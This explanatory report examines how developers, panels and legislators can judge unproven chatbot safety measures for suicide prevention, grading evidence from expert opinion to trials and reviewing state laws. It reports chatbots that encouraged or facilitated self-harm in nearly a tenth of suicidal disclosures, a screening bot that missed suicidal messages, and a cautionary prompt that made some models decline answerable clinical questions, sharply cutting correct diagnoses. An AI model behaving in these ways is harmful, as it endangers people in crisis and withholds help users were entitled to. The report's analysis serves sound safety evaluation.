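# How to decide whether to deploy unproven safety measures on AI systems

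## Unproven safety measures and why someone must decide about them

A safety measure is a change to an AI system, or to how people use it, intended to reduce harm. Examples include a line of text reminding users that a chatbot is not human and a program that monitors conversations for signs of suicide risk. Developers, hospitals and legislators often add such measures before anyone has shown that they work. Some probably work, others may do nothing, and a few may hurt the people they are meant to protect.

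The pressure to act is greatest in suicide prevention. NPR (2026) estimates from data released by OpenAI that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT. Families have alleged that chatbots contributed to deaths. A company in that position will want to act quickly, but a controlled trial takes time.

A measure is unproven when there is no adequate evidence that it reduces the harm it targets in the setting where people will use it. Efficacy is the size of the wanted effect under test conditions, and effectiveness is its size in ordinary use. A measure can have high efficacy but little effectiveness. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), for instance, reports tests of a prompt change in clinical language models on published benchmark questions, with no patients, and states that the results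 do not establish a benefit to patients. An unproven measure may still turn out to work very well.

A measure's burdens count against its hoped-for effect. A burden is any harm or inconvenience the measure causes someone, such as distress, lost privacy, lost help, delay or a false alarm. It can fall on people other than the user, such as a sister who gets an alarming message at three in the morning. Harm caused by the measure itself is called iatrogenic harm, a term from medicine. Writers on chatbots often use the term more loosely. Psychiatric Times (2025), for example, uses the heading "Iatrogenic Harms" for what chatbots themselves do to people, such as validating self-destructive thoughts. The narrower sense is the useful one for deciding about safety measures, because the harm in question comes from the safeguard, on top of whatever the chatbot does.

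Unproven safety measures also differ from unproven AI products in what they should be compared with. A hospital considering a therapy chatbot has to ask whether patients are better off with it than without it. If a company is considering adding a suicide alert to a chatbot with millions of users, the comparison is with the same chatbot without the alert, and rejecting the alert leaves users with the risks they already face. Most published advice is about products. For example, the trade article *Growing Demand for Ethics Expertise to Evaluate AI Tools Before Use* recommends that hospitals involve ethicists from the start of development and procurement, rather than after someone has picked a tool. That is sensible for safety measures too, but they seldom go through procurement, and people may question them less than they would a new product because they are labeled "safety".

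### Messages, alerts and instructions

Some safety measures are messages shown to users, such as the reminders that a chatbot is not human, which laws in New York and California require at regular intervals. They are meant to make people less attached to a chatbot by repeatedly telling them that it feels nothing. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this reasoning in an opinion paper, summarised in the UW-Milwaukee press release *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to and get attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it is not a person who could judge or tease them. Reminding a lonely person that their one source of comfort is not human could make them lonelier. In the most extreme case, the researchers suggest, it could feed a wish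 to leave this reality and join the chatbot in its own.

Part of the argument has some experimental support. In the experiment behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of the participants who saw no AI label still knew that they had talked to a chatbot. The part about distress is much more speculative. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo did not run a trial, and they want research on when to send reminders and when to withhold them, not an end to reminders. Their paper does show that the case for the legal requirement rests on an intuition.

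A measure can also use software to flag a conversation and then involve a person, such as a moderator, clinician or relative. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one such measure, which notifies a friend or family member when a user seems to be in serious danger of self-harm.

Finally, developers can change the model's training or its instructions. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples, or change its system prompt, the standing text it receives before a user types anything. Researchers at Vals AI and Stanford University tried a system prompt for teenage users in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), and it reduced safety failures in simulated conversations but didn't eliminate them. Users never see these changes, so they can hardly complain about them or opt out.

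### How much is already in use without evidence

Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most systematic count in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*. They searched seven databases and search engines, screened 1,899 records and kept 21 studies from 11 countries, each about a chatbot built for mental health. Most of the chatbots had at least one technical safeguard. Twelve used fine-tuning, nine used prompt engineering (carefully writing the model's instructions), and some used both. Fewer added filters and risk classifiers (programs that sort messages by how dangerous they look).

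There is little evidence that the safeguards reduced harm. Only two of the 21 studies formally monitored adverse events, and none defined what an adverse event would be for a chatbot. In a trial of the chatbot Woebot, researchers logged four instances of undesired behaviour, none of them serious. In a trial of Therabot, clinicians supervised every response and had to step in 13 times, for example to correct inappropriate medical advice. Because they read everything Therabot wrote, they were in a position to notice problems. These counts therefore don't show that Therabot was more dangerous than Woebot, or that either was worse than the 19 chatbots whose makers did no formal monitoring.

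HopeBot, a chatbot that screens for depression, is the clearest failure in the set. Its developers relied on structured prompts to keep it on script and prevent inappropriate responses. When testers sent it simulated suicidal messages, it replied with generic assurances and did not direct them to emergency care. Olisaeloka and colleagues infer that chatbots with several layers of protection did better than those with prompts alone. They may well be right, but the comparison is weak because there was so little monitoring, and the review could only synthesise the studies in narrative form. At least five of the studies also excluded people with suicidal thoughts. This was a reasonable way to protect participants, but it means those studies can show very little about how the safeguards work for the people who most need them.

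The review includes few commercial systems, but most people who talk to a chatbot about their troubles use a general-purpose one. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) covers such chatbots. It is a primer for a workshop of Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies, and OpenAI hosted the workshop. The primer draws on public documents and conversations with experts, so it cannot measure effects, but it shows how much companies' practices differ. As of February 2026, Anthropic ran a classifier that brought up a crisis banner in its chatbot Claude. Google's Gemini redirected users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. ChatGPT offered hotlines and "grounding" exercises, which are meant to calm people by directing their attention to the senses. Meta supplied outside developers with a safety classifier and let them decide whether to turn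 protections on. The documents were much less clear about how the companies determine whether these measures work. Workshop participants broadly agreed that it is not enough for each company to measure its own system against its own rubric.

Saltz and Leibowicz also give a reason to think that a common safeguard may do harm. They argue that ending the conversation and displaying a hotline number, though seemingly cautious, can amount to abandoning someone in a crisis from a clinical point of view. Clinicians prefer a "warm handoff", in which the person who is already helping connects the patient directly to the next helper. The primer cites research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which warm handoffs did better than electronic referrals. That research concerns human clinics, and whether a chatbot can make a warm handoff is an open question. Still, at least one chatbot in the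 review by Olisaeloka and colleagues blocked further use of the app once it had detected a safety concern.

MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (February 2026) calls the hotline link the "gold standard" for a safe response, but adds that there is little data to support even this measure.

### Two errors and four decisions

Whoever decides about an unproven safety measure can make a mistake either by deploying one that is useless or harmful, or by withholding one that would have helped.

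Useless safety measures do harm. Even a small burden adds up over millions of users, and a team that believes it has dealt with a problem will probably stop looking for a better answer. Withholding a useful measure also does harm, but that harm is harder to see. If an alert frightens a user away from the chatbot, she may write an angry post about it. If the company sends no alert when one would have brought her brother to the door in time, nobody will ever know. A company that counts only complaints will therefore underestimate the harm of withholding measures. A company that fears headlines about a death may instead add every safeguard anyone proposes. It is hard to say in general which bias is stronger.

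It can adopt a measure, deploy it while testing, postpone it, or reject it. Adopting means releasing the measure to everyone it is for, on the judgement that the evidence is good enough or the burdens are trivial. Deploying while testing means releasing it in a way that will show whether it works, with a plan for withdrawing it. Postponing means holding the measure until specific evidence arrives. The decision should name that evidence, since otherwise postponing turns into rejection by default. Rejecting means declining the measure as proposed and giving the reasons. While a measure is postponed, users keep talking to the chatbot with whatever protection they have now, so postponing is not a neutral choice.

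Medicine has two institutions for decisions roughly like this. In clinical ethics consultation, a trained person or a committee advises on what to do in a particular patient's care. Doctors, patients or relatives can ask for this advice when they disagree or are unsure, and it is usually not binding. A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, must approve a study on people before it starts. Its members read the study plan, weigh the risks to participants, and can demand changes or refuse approval.

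Neither institution was created to judge software safeguards, and there appears to be no published procedure specifically for deciding about safety measures. Anyone who wants one has to assemble it from medicine, research ethics and company practice, checking at each step whether a rule written for an unproven drug or an unproven AI tool still makes sense for, say, a new line in a system prompt.

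### The contact-alert case

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a general-purpose chatbot for adults. It wants to let each user choose a contact, and to alert that contact when its classifier detects suicide risk in the user's conversations. In the company's tests, the classifier's results mostly matched clinicians' labels of the same conversations. The company has no data on what contacts do when they receive an alert, or on whether users are safer afterwards. It also has not decided whether an employee should read the conversation before an alert is sent, or how much to tell the contact.

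The case resembles Trusted Contact, an optional feature that OpenAI began to roll out on May 7, 2026. It becomes active only if the contact accepts an invitation within a week. If the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the situation, within an hour if possible. If they share the concern, the contact gets a brief notice that self-harm came up, without a transcript or details of the chat.

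OpenAI's rationale for the feature is that social connection protects people against suicide, and the company consulted clinicians, researchers and the American Psychological Association. Its announcement contains no outcome data. The protective effect of social connection is well supported, but whether an automated notice produces that kind of connection still needs testing. There is some evidence of demand. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, told NPR that people in her focus groups, who had lived with suicidal thoughts, wanted an option like this that they could set up while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was more doubtful. She said that people who are seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden on others, and she was not sure that a chatbot can get them past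 that belief. She wants to see research on the feature's impact before she believes that it saves lives.

False alarms are also a concern. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over a couple of years. So even a classifier that perfectly identified high-risk users would mostly flag people who were not going to die by suicide. An alert might still help many of them, but it might also lead some to stop confiding in the chatbot, much as some people avoid helplines because they fear being committed to a psychiatric hospital.

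A measure's efficacy can also differ from its effectiveness. An alert that works every time for the people who have switched it on will still prevent few deaths if hardly anyone at risk has done so. When NPR looked for Trusted Contact in September 2026, a colleague who signed up as a new user saw no mention of it. When she asked the chatbot about it, it at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI spoke of "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

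## Stating the proposal and grading the evidence

Nobody can judge a safety measure until someone has written down what it should do and why it should work. This proposal usually fits on two pages and should cover the harm the measure targets, the people it affects, the mechanism, the alternative to compare it with, the known failures, and a result that would show the measure doesn't work. Clinical trial protocols already include most of this, and the list applies to software safeguards with little change. The proposal and its supporting evidence form the dossier that a panel reviews.

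### What the proposer writes down

The company with the contact alert would do much better to define the harm as "suicide attempts by adult users in the month after the chatbot detects a risk" than as "risks to vulnerable users", which is so vague that almost any later result would count as an improvement. With the specific definition, the company also has to choose which outcome to judge the alert by, since an alert could prevent attempts while making users more distressed, or comfort them without preventing any attempts.

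The people affected include the users who switch the alert on, the contacts who receive it, and any employees who read the conversations. The proposer should also name the people the measure will miss or endanger. Some of the loneliest users have nobody to nominate, and other users may nominate a partner who is contributing to the problem.

The mechanism is best written as a chain. For the alert to prevent an attempt, the user must have switched the alert on and must say something revealing to the chatbot, the classifier must catch it, and the contact must see the notice in time and respond in a way that helps. If each of these five links held 70% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold about 17% of the time. The company has data only on the classifier, and even an excellent result there is not evidence that the other four links hold.

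The company should define the alternative more precisely than "no alert." The chatbot probably shows a hotline number already, so the company should compare the alert with the hotline number alone. It should also consider milder versions, such as a message that encourages the user to write to the contact herself. If a milder version works as well, there is little reason to send an automatic notice.

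The list of known failures should include failures of similar measures elsewhere. For a classifier, these would include errors on jokes, song lyrics, fiction, slang, and languages the company hasn't tested. The proposer is badly placed to compile this list and should ask someone who dislikes the idea.

Proposals most often leave out the result that would count against them. The company could commit to withdrawing the alert if users with it mention suicidal thoughts at least a fifth less often than similar users without it, because that would suggest that people have stopped confiding in the chatbot. The exact threshold is debatable, but the company should set it before the data arrive and choose a result that could really happen.

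### Grades of evidence

Medicine ranks evidence mainly by how well a method rules out other explanations. For AI safety measures, how far the test is from real use also matters. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, can be a tightly controlled experiment and still provide no evidence about users. The grades below therefore run from evidence furthest from users' lives to evidence closest to them, with the contact alert as the example.

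| Grade | Example | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion and user reports | Psychologists expect the alert to help because social connection protects people | Whether the alert has any effect, and in which direction |
| Benchmark test | The classifier agrees with clinicians' labels on stored conversations | What contacts do with a notice, and whether users talk differently once they know about it |
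| Simulated users | Language models play people in crisis, and alerts go out at the right moments | Whether real people behave like the simulation |
| Trial with real users | The company offers the alert to a random half of its users and compares the two halves | Rare harms, late effects, and effects on people outside the trial |

A higher grade does not make up for a poor study. For example, a careful benchmark can provide better evidence than a trial that loses half its participants.

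### What experts believe and what users report

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 measures, including third-party audits before a model's release and safety incident reporting. The experts considered many of the measures effective and feasible, and the three most popular won more than 60% agreement in every area of risk. The survey is a good record of what informed people believed at the time, but it measured perceived effectiveness and did not compare harms with and without an audit. Experts who have read the same papers can also easily agree for the same bad reason.

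In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predicted death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested these drugs against a placebo. Two of them suppressed the irregular beats, but more patients died on them than on the placebo. Expert agreement is still a good guide to what to test and which harms to look for.

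The February 2026 paper by Laestadius and Campos-Castillo on reminders of a chatbot's non-human nature gets the same grade because it is an opinion paper, not a trial. Its strength is that it disputes a specific step in the mechanism, the assumption that users forget they are talking to something non-human. The experiment with unlabelled chatbots supports this objection, although people in a short experiment may differ from someone who has confided in the same companion for a year.

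Nobody appears to have tested the more serious claim, that reminders deepen loneliness. To test it, researchers would need to recruit people who already have a long relationship with a chatbot, send reminders to a random half of them, and measure everyone's loneliness and suicidal thoughts as well as attachment. If they measured only attachment, they could judge the reminders a success even though participants had become more miserable. A panel that has read the paper should therefore add loneliness to the outcomes it asks about, but should not record that reminders are harmful.

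It is easy to read too much into users' own reports. Shankar, Lim and Xu (2026), in *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, reviewed 27 studies of chatbots in mental healthcare and cited one, by Collins and others, as evidence that guardrails "paradoxically worsened outcomes". Someone proposing to remove a guardrail could easily use that claim as support.

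The original study does not support it. *ChatGPT as therapy* (Collins, Lekkas and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,594 Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for mental health, coded each post for 33 items, and modelled which items tended to occur together. Positive sentiment and personal benefit were among the most frequent codes, but users also reported serious drawbacks, including restrictions by ChatGPT that could harm them or make their symptoms worse. The study had no comparison group and did not follow anyone's health over time. It therefore establishes that some users experienced the restrictions as harmful, but it cannot show that users with guardrails fared worse than they would have without them.

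In a smaller study, *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people about using chatbots for their mental health, and most described the chatbots as understanding and patient. According to a passage quoted in PsyPost's *Generative AI chatbots like ChatGPT can act as an emotional sanctuary*, the only distressing experiences came when safety guardrails left people feeling rejected at a vulnerable moment. This complaint is hard to dismiss because it appears in two independent studies. But both studies rely on what users report, and while people can describe feeling rejected by a guardrail, they will probably never know if one steered them away from a dangerous answer. User reports therefore reveal the burdens of guardrails much better than the benefits, and a panel that relied on them alone would remove too many safeguards.

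### Benchmark tests and the choice of judge

Benchmark scores are precise, but they can depend heavily on who does the scoring. A clear example is *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, a 2026 study by the physician Koyar Afrasyab. The safety measure was a longer instruction for models that answer clinical questions. It told the model to list the evidence present and missing, judge whether the evidence was sufficient, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it wasn't. Four models each answered 300 questions, many with relevant details removed, both with and without the instruction, which produced 1,200 pairs of answers.

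A fifth model, acting as judge, checked for "unsafe overconfidence", which roughly means giving a definite recommendation on insufficient information without admitting uncertainty or asking for what was missing. By its count, the rate fell from 49.3% to 24.7%.

Afrasyab then had a judge from another company's model family score the same answers under the same rubric, and the effect shrank to 13.1 points. Among the answers both judges scored, the first judge rated 1,147 unsafe that the second rated safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times. Physicians who were not told the model, instruction or verdict agreed with the second judge in all 46 disputed cases they could assess. In a separate sample of 120 answers, the physicians considered 6.7% unsafe, while the first judge rated 44% unsafe. By the physicians' standard, there were hardly enough unsafe answers for a 25-point fall to be possible.

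The first judge rarely missed an answer that the physicians called unsafe, so it is useful as a screen. But that finding rests on six to eight unsafe answers. One of the three physicians returned ratings that looked like a filled-in template, and Afrasyab excluded them. The remaining physician ratings show that the judge's results were exaggerated, but there are too few to estimate by how much.

Afrasyab tested the same headings with other instructions on part of the questions, to check whether the full instruction changed behaviour or the headings alone improved the judge's ratings. The first judge rated 46.7% of answers unsafe with the ordinary prompt, 37.7% with the headings but no advice to hold back, and 22.9% with the full instruction. When the headings came with an order to commit to a definite answer, the rate rose to 79.8%. The headings alone clearly did not earn a safe rating, so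 the change in behaviour is real. A dossier must also name the alternative against which it compares a measure, because the measured benefit depends on it. The full instruction lowered the unsafe rate by about 24 points compared with the ordinary prompt, and by about 15 compared with the bare headings.

The instruction had a price. Its main outcome counted declining to answer as safe, even if the question was perfectly answerable, so a model that never diagnosed anybody would have scored perfectly. Afrasyab therefore also looked at 330 cases in which the model had all the information it needed. Correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. The models differed enormously:

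| Model | Fall in overconfident answers, first judge (points) | Fall in correct diagnoses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43 | 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 | 58 |

The same text barely lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy but cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 75% to 17%. A panel that saw only the average would have made the wrong decision for at least one of them. The reported average loss is 30 points, but the four models' losses average 19, so Gemini must have supplied far more than a quarter of the cases. The panel also couldn't decide by subtracting one column from the other, because the columns come from different questions and missed diagnoses aren't equivalent to overconfident ones. The diagnosis scores are provisional, given what happened with the other judge, because they come from a single AI judge that no clinician has checked.

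Benchmark testing is still useful. The study cost little, put no patient at risk, and uncovered a serious burden before anyone deployed the instruction. Most benchmark results reach a panel without a second judge, a human check, or any measure of how much help was lost, but the panel can ask for all three.

### Simulated users and simulated groups

Unlike a list of questions, a simulation can test a chatbot over a conversation that develops. In VERA-MH, a framework from the mental health company Spring Health, one language model plays a person who may be at risk of suicide and another scores the chatbot's responses. Shankar and colleagues count it among the emerging shared safety standards. VERA-MH tests safety, not efficacy. It can show that a chatbot overlooks a veiled threat or never suggests human help, which is useful to know before release, but not whether a person who received the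 approved response was any better off. A company that ran it with and without a proposed measure would therefore learn only whether the measure changes the chatbot's replies. The same limit applies to the teenage system prompt in SAFE-Teen, whose conversations were also simulated.

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) reports that in simulations of groups of AI agents, instructions meant to make the agents behave ethically reduced "collective pathology" in English but increased it in Japanese. If that held generally, a safety measure approved on English tests could do harm in countries that use other languages.

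Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, placed ten simulated people in a residential facility under an authority figure. Over 15 turns, the scenario escalated from social friction to sexual coercion, exclusion and enforced silence. Some agents were given a short instruction to refuse to take part in harmful or coercive situations and to protect the vulnerable. In the first study, none, 20%, 50%, 80% or all of the agents received it, in English or Japanese. Fukui ran each combination 15 times, for 150 runs in total.

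He scored each run on an index of his own:

collective pathology = z(private monologue) + z(sexual content) − z(protective speech)

Each term is the share of utterances of that kind, and z means that the share is measured in standard deviations from the average. A program identified sexual and protective content by keywords, and private monologue by the brackets or asterisks around it. Fukui compared the runs in which every agent had the instructions with those in which none did, using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages in units of their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. In English, g was −1.844, a very large fall. In Japanese, it was +0.771, a fairly large rise, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.064 to 1.923, so the effect could be close to zero.

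Fukui attributes the reversal to the kind of protection the agents offered. In Japanese, about 89% of protective utterances were appeals to harmony, such as calls for everybody to support each other, compared with 41% in English, where agents more often defended a particular person or proposed a change of procedure. The explanation is plausible, because an appeal to harmony during a coercive episode may well smooth things over for the aggressor. But the Japanese figure was also 89% without the instructions. The instructions also increased protective speech in Japanese, which by the formula should lower the index, so something else must have raised it.

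The change in the index probably came from private monologue. In a second study, with 1,174 runs in 16 languages, the index rose in eight languages and fell in the other eight. Fukui found that the difference between the two groups came from monologue alone, with no reliable difference in sexual or protective content. He reads monologue as withdrawal, as when a patient in group therapy stops talking to the others. But an agent that writes down a private worry when the coercion begins has not obviously harmed anyone. The Japanese groups even look better on refusals. At the turn with coerced intimacy, 74% of the fully instructed Japanese agents refused, compared with 37% of the English ones.

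His second index, for "dissociation", has a more basic problem. It adds monologue and protective speech and subtracts sexual content, so a group that did exactly what the instructions asked, speaking up more and producing less sexual content, would score as more dissociated. This makes it much less surprising that dissociation rose in 15 of the 16 languages.

The work is a preprint by a single author, and the simulated agents do not represent any measured group of people. The first study was exploratory, although the abstract describes all four as preregistered. Its main experiment confirmed none of the four hypotheses from the pilot, and the reversal was a surprise. Fukui gave the safety text in English even when the agents spoke Japanese. Many real systems work that way, but the first study therefore can't separate an effect of Japanese from an effect of mixing two languages.

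The most important limit comes from Fukui's own fourth study. His first three studies used one model, Llama 3.3 70B. The fourth tested two others, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, with ten runs of each combination. In English the index fell for both, clearly for one (g = −1.210) and uncertainly for the other (g = −0.617). Fukui concluded that the Japanese reversal was specific to the model. That conclusion is not quite firm, because the instructions did not reliably raise protective vocabulary in either new model and so may have had little effect on them.

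Given these results, a developer with Japanese users should test a measure in Japanese, on the model that will be deployed. The results don't justify removing safety instructions from a product, and they don't show whether Japanese users come to harm.

### Trials and surrogate outcomes

Randomised trials are scarce, and most don't test safety measures. Only three of the 27 studies that Shankar and colleagues reviewed were randomised controlled trials, with 210, 865 and 40 participants. All three tested a chatbot as a treatment for depression or anxiety, and all reported improvement. In the Therabot trial, the effect on depression was large, at 0.845 standard deviations. These results don't show that a safeguard inside the chatbot works, because testing that would require giving both groups the same chatbot and varying only the safeguard. Of the 27 studies, 18 lacked a control group and 15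 had fewer than 50 participants. None followed people for more than 12 weeks, so a measure that slowly teaches users to hide their feelings could pass all of them.

Researchers don't simply count suicides, because a trial would need too many people. If three or four in every hundred high-risk people die, as Litman's figure suggests, and an alert prevents a fifth of those deaths, the usual formula gives a trial of roughly 10,000 high-risk people in each group, followed for two years, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the alert prevented a tenth, each group would need about 40,000. A classifier that also flags people at lower risk would require even larger groups. A very large company could perhaps recruit that many users, but it would also have to find out who had died.

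So nearly everyone measures a surrogate outcome, something easier to measure that stands in for the harm they care about, as irregular heartbeats once stood in for death. Surrogates are unavoidable here, but some are much better than others. A useful check is to ask how the safety measure could improve the surrogate without reducing the harm. Afrasyab's instruction could do this by making a model refuse questions it could have answered. With the contact alert, people might stop mentioning suicide to the chatbot. The company might then see fewer of these conversations and conclude that the alert worked, even though users might only have moved to a chatbot that doesn't tell their relatives.

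Agreement between a classifier and clinicians is a distant surrogate because it measures labels, not events. Whether contacts open the notice is a somewhat closer one. Whether they reach the user within a few hours and whether the user is later glad they did are closer still, and both are quite feasible to ask about. None of these replaces data on attempts. When a proposer offers a surrogate, the panel should ask what evidence connects it to the harm and whether that evidence comes from a similar measure.

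### Signs of a weak dossier

Some signs of a weak dossier are visible on a first reading. It often cites a review for a striking finding without mentioning the original source, so a collection of Reddit posts can end up presented as proof that guardrails worsen outcomes. It may also use evidence from a related subject, such as citing a trial of a therapy chatbot to support an alert. Checking the two or three most important citations takes an afternoon and is probably the best use of a reviewer's time.

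An average across all models, languages or ages may also hide a group for whom the measure is useless or harmful, so the proposer should be able to break it down. If an AI judge did the scoring, the proposer should name it in the dossier and report how often clinicians agreed with it. The model's version and the date of testing also matter. Afrasyab limits his conclusions to the models he names, in the period when he ran them, so strictly speaking, a company that has since switched models has no result for its new one.

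A report of no harms is weak evidence of safety unless somebody looked for them. In most of the studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, nobody formally checked for harms, so we would expect a clean record whether or not any occurred. The dossier should record who looked for harms, how, and for how long.

Sometimes a dossier contains a test that the measure could fail, but the test is very easy to pass. Fukui predicted that alignment instructions would increase dissociation more in languages from cultures that accept hierarchy, and set the threshold at a correlation above 0.3. He had already seen a correlation of 0.563 in the first half of his data, and he registered the prediction 17 minutes before collecting the rest. The final correlation was 0.474, which did not reach conventional statistical significance (p = 0.064), and he counted the prediction as supported. To his credit,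 he reports all of this, including the times. A panel can ask a company when it chose its threshold and what it already knew at that point.

A good dossier can look bad because it admits its flaws. Afrasyab lists eight limitations and describes the physician whose ratings he threw out, while a sales document for a similar product would probably mention neither. If reviewers mark down every admitted flaw, proposers will learn to stop admitting them. The contact-alert company would do better to write that it has one encouraging result, on the classifier, and no data on what happens after a notice goes out.

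## Finding out what law and company rules already require

An ethics panel can decide only what the law and binding company policy leave open. If a state requires a company to tell users that its chatbot is not human, the panel can't vote to remove that message. It may still have a say in how the message reads, when it appears and whether anyone measures its effects. So before the panel meets, someone should find out which parts of the proposal law or company policy already settles.

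### What three states require

State legislatures are passing chatbot laws quickly. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), counts about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, 16 of which became law. New York and California had passed chatbot laws the year before, and several states, including Washington, modelled their proposals on California's.

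The first thing to check is whether a law covers the chatbot. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. A general-purpose chatbot can probably do all of this, whatever its maker calls it. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), or HB 2225, has a similar definition. Both laws exempt most customer service bots and some video game characters and voice assistants.

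New York's definition of an "AI companion" is narrower. It covers only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask emotional questions unprompted, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters, according to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). The law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot could therefore argue that the law doesn't cover the chatbot, even if many users treat it as a friend.

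| Law | Reminders that the chatbot is not human | Breaks | Suicide protocol | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Known minors, at least every three hours; other users only if a reasonable person would be misled | The three-hour message to minors must suggest one | For all users: prevent suicide and self-harm content, refer people to a crisis service | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation |
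| New York | All users, at the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours | No rule | For all users: "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts, with a referral | No rule |
| Washington HB 2225, from January 1, 2027 | All users, at the start and at least every three hours; minors at least every hour | No required suggestion, but operators must try to stop chatbots from discouraging minors' breaks | For all users: "reasonable methods" to detect self-harm, including eating disorders, with a referral | No rule, but operators must publish how many referrals they made |

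None of the three requires a company to show that its reminders or its protocol reduce harm. California comes closest, but its clause on evidence is about how an operator measures suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators in California must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and what their protocols are. A rise in referrals from 50,000 to 100,000 could mean that more people were in crisis, that the chatbot had more users, or that its classifier had started to flag song lyrics by mistake. The statute limits the report to the items it lists, so a company with good data on what happened to users after a referral couldn't include that data, though it could publish it elsewhere.

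The word "reasonable" might indirectly make evidence of effectiveness relevant. A company that knew its classifier missed most suicidal messages would have trouble calling its efforts reasonable. But Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out that New York's law doesn't define the word beyond the referral to crisis services. The law also doesn't explain what counts as an "expression" of self-harm.

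### California's replacement for the three-hour reminder

California changed its rules on September 10, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119. The law is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors, including the three-hour reminder. It keeps the suicide protocol for all users and the notice for people who might otherwise be misled.

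The new law requires that children get usage reminders and a notice that they are talking to an AI system. The notice must be repeated "periodically" during long conversations, with no fixed interval. The default settings limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change them. If the operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent with a linked account (unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm) or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Notifying a parent is similar to the contact alert, except that the alert goes to a chosen friend.

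A company should look up the rules that will apply on its launch date, since they may differ from those in force when the proposal was written. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) reports that the California law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but that most of the new duties start on July 1. The section that deletes the old reminder requirement has no later date, so unless another clause delays the deletion, minors in California could go six months without a guaranteed reminder. Another bill, SB 300, would amend the same part of the code, and LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026) lists it as pending before an Assembly committee in July 2026.

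Adam's Law also requires more evidence. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that admits children must document a risk assessment that includes the results of any evaluations of the harms the law covers. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. By January 2028, it must also test the safety features with children and parents to see whether they can find and use them. These tests can identify controls that parents can't find and so can't use, but a control that is easy to find may still not make a family safer. Independent audits, required by January 2029, check whether the operator complies with the law. A company could pass an audit with measures that have no effect, as long as they seemed a reasonable response to the risks it had identified.

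A new safety measure may trigger this process. The law defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it performs. A longer crisis script might not qualify, but a system that reads children's conversations and notifies their parents could.

### Should legislators mandate unproven measures?

The best argument for acting early is that people are being hurt while researchers work. JCOTS cites an analysis of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that long chatbot use had seriously harmed them. When they disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. These users came forward because things had gone badly, so the percentages are weak evidence about typical conversations, but they show that a chatbot can fail repeatedly with people in danger.

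JCOTS also draws on the history of social media. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms mental health, and in the meantime companies have made voluntary promises that mostly didn't work. The study cites Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, who argue that companies in several industries have used the difficulty of reaching scientific answers to delay accountability. If a legislature waits for conclusive evidence, companies may therefore be able to delay it for as long as they like, particularly if they hold the data.

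JCOTS lists many voluntary safeguards that chatbot companies already have for minors, from OpenAI's age prediction to Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats. But it complains that outsiders have little information about how well these safeguards work, and that companies often change the terms or fail to follow through. A legal duty would make such measures harder to drop quietly. It might also protect a careful company from losing users to a careless one. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly supported Adam's Law, and this protection could be one reason.

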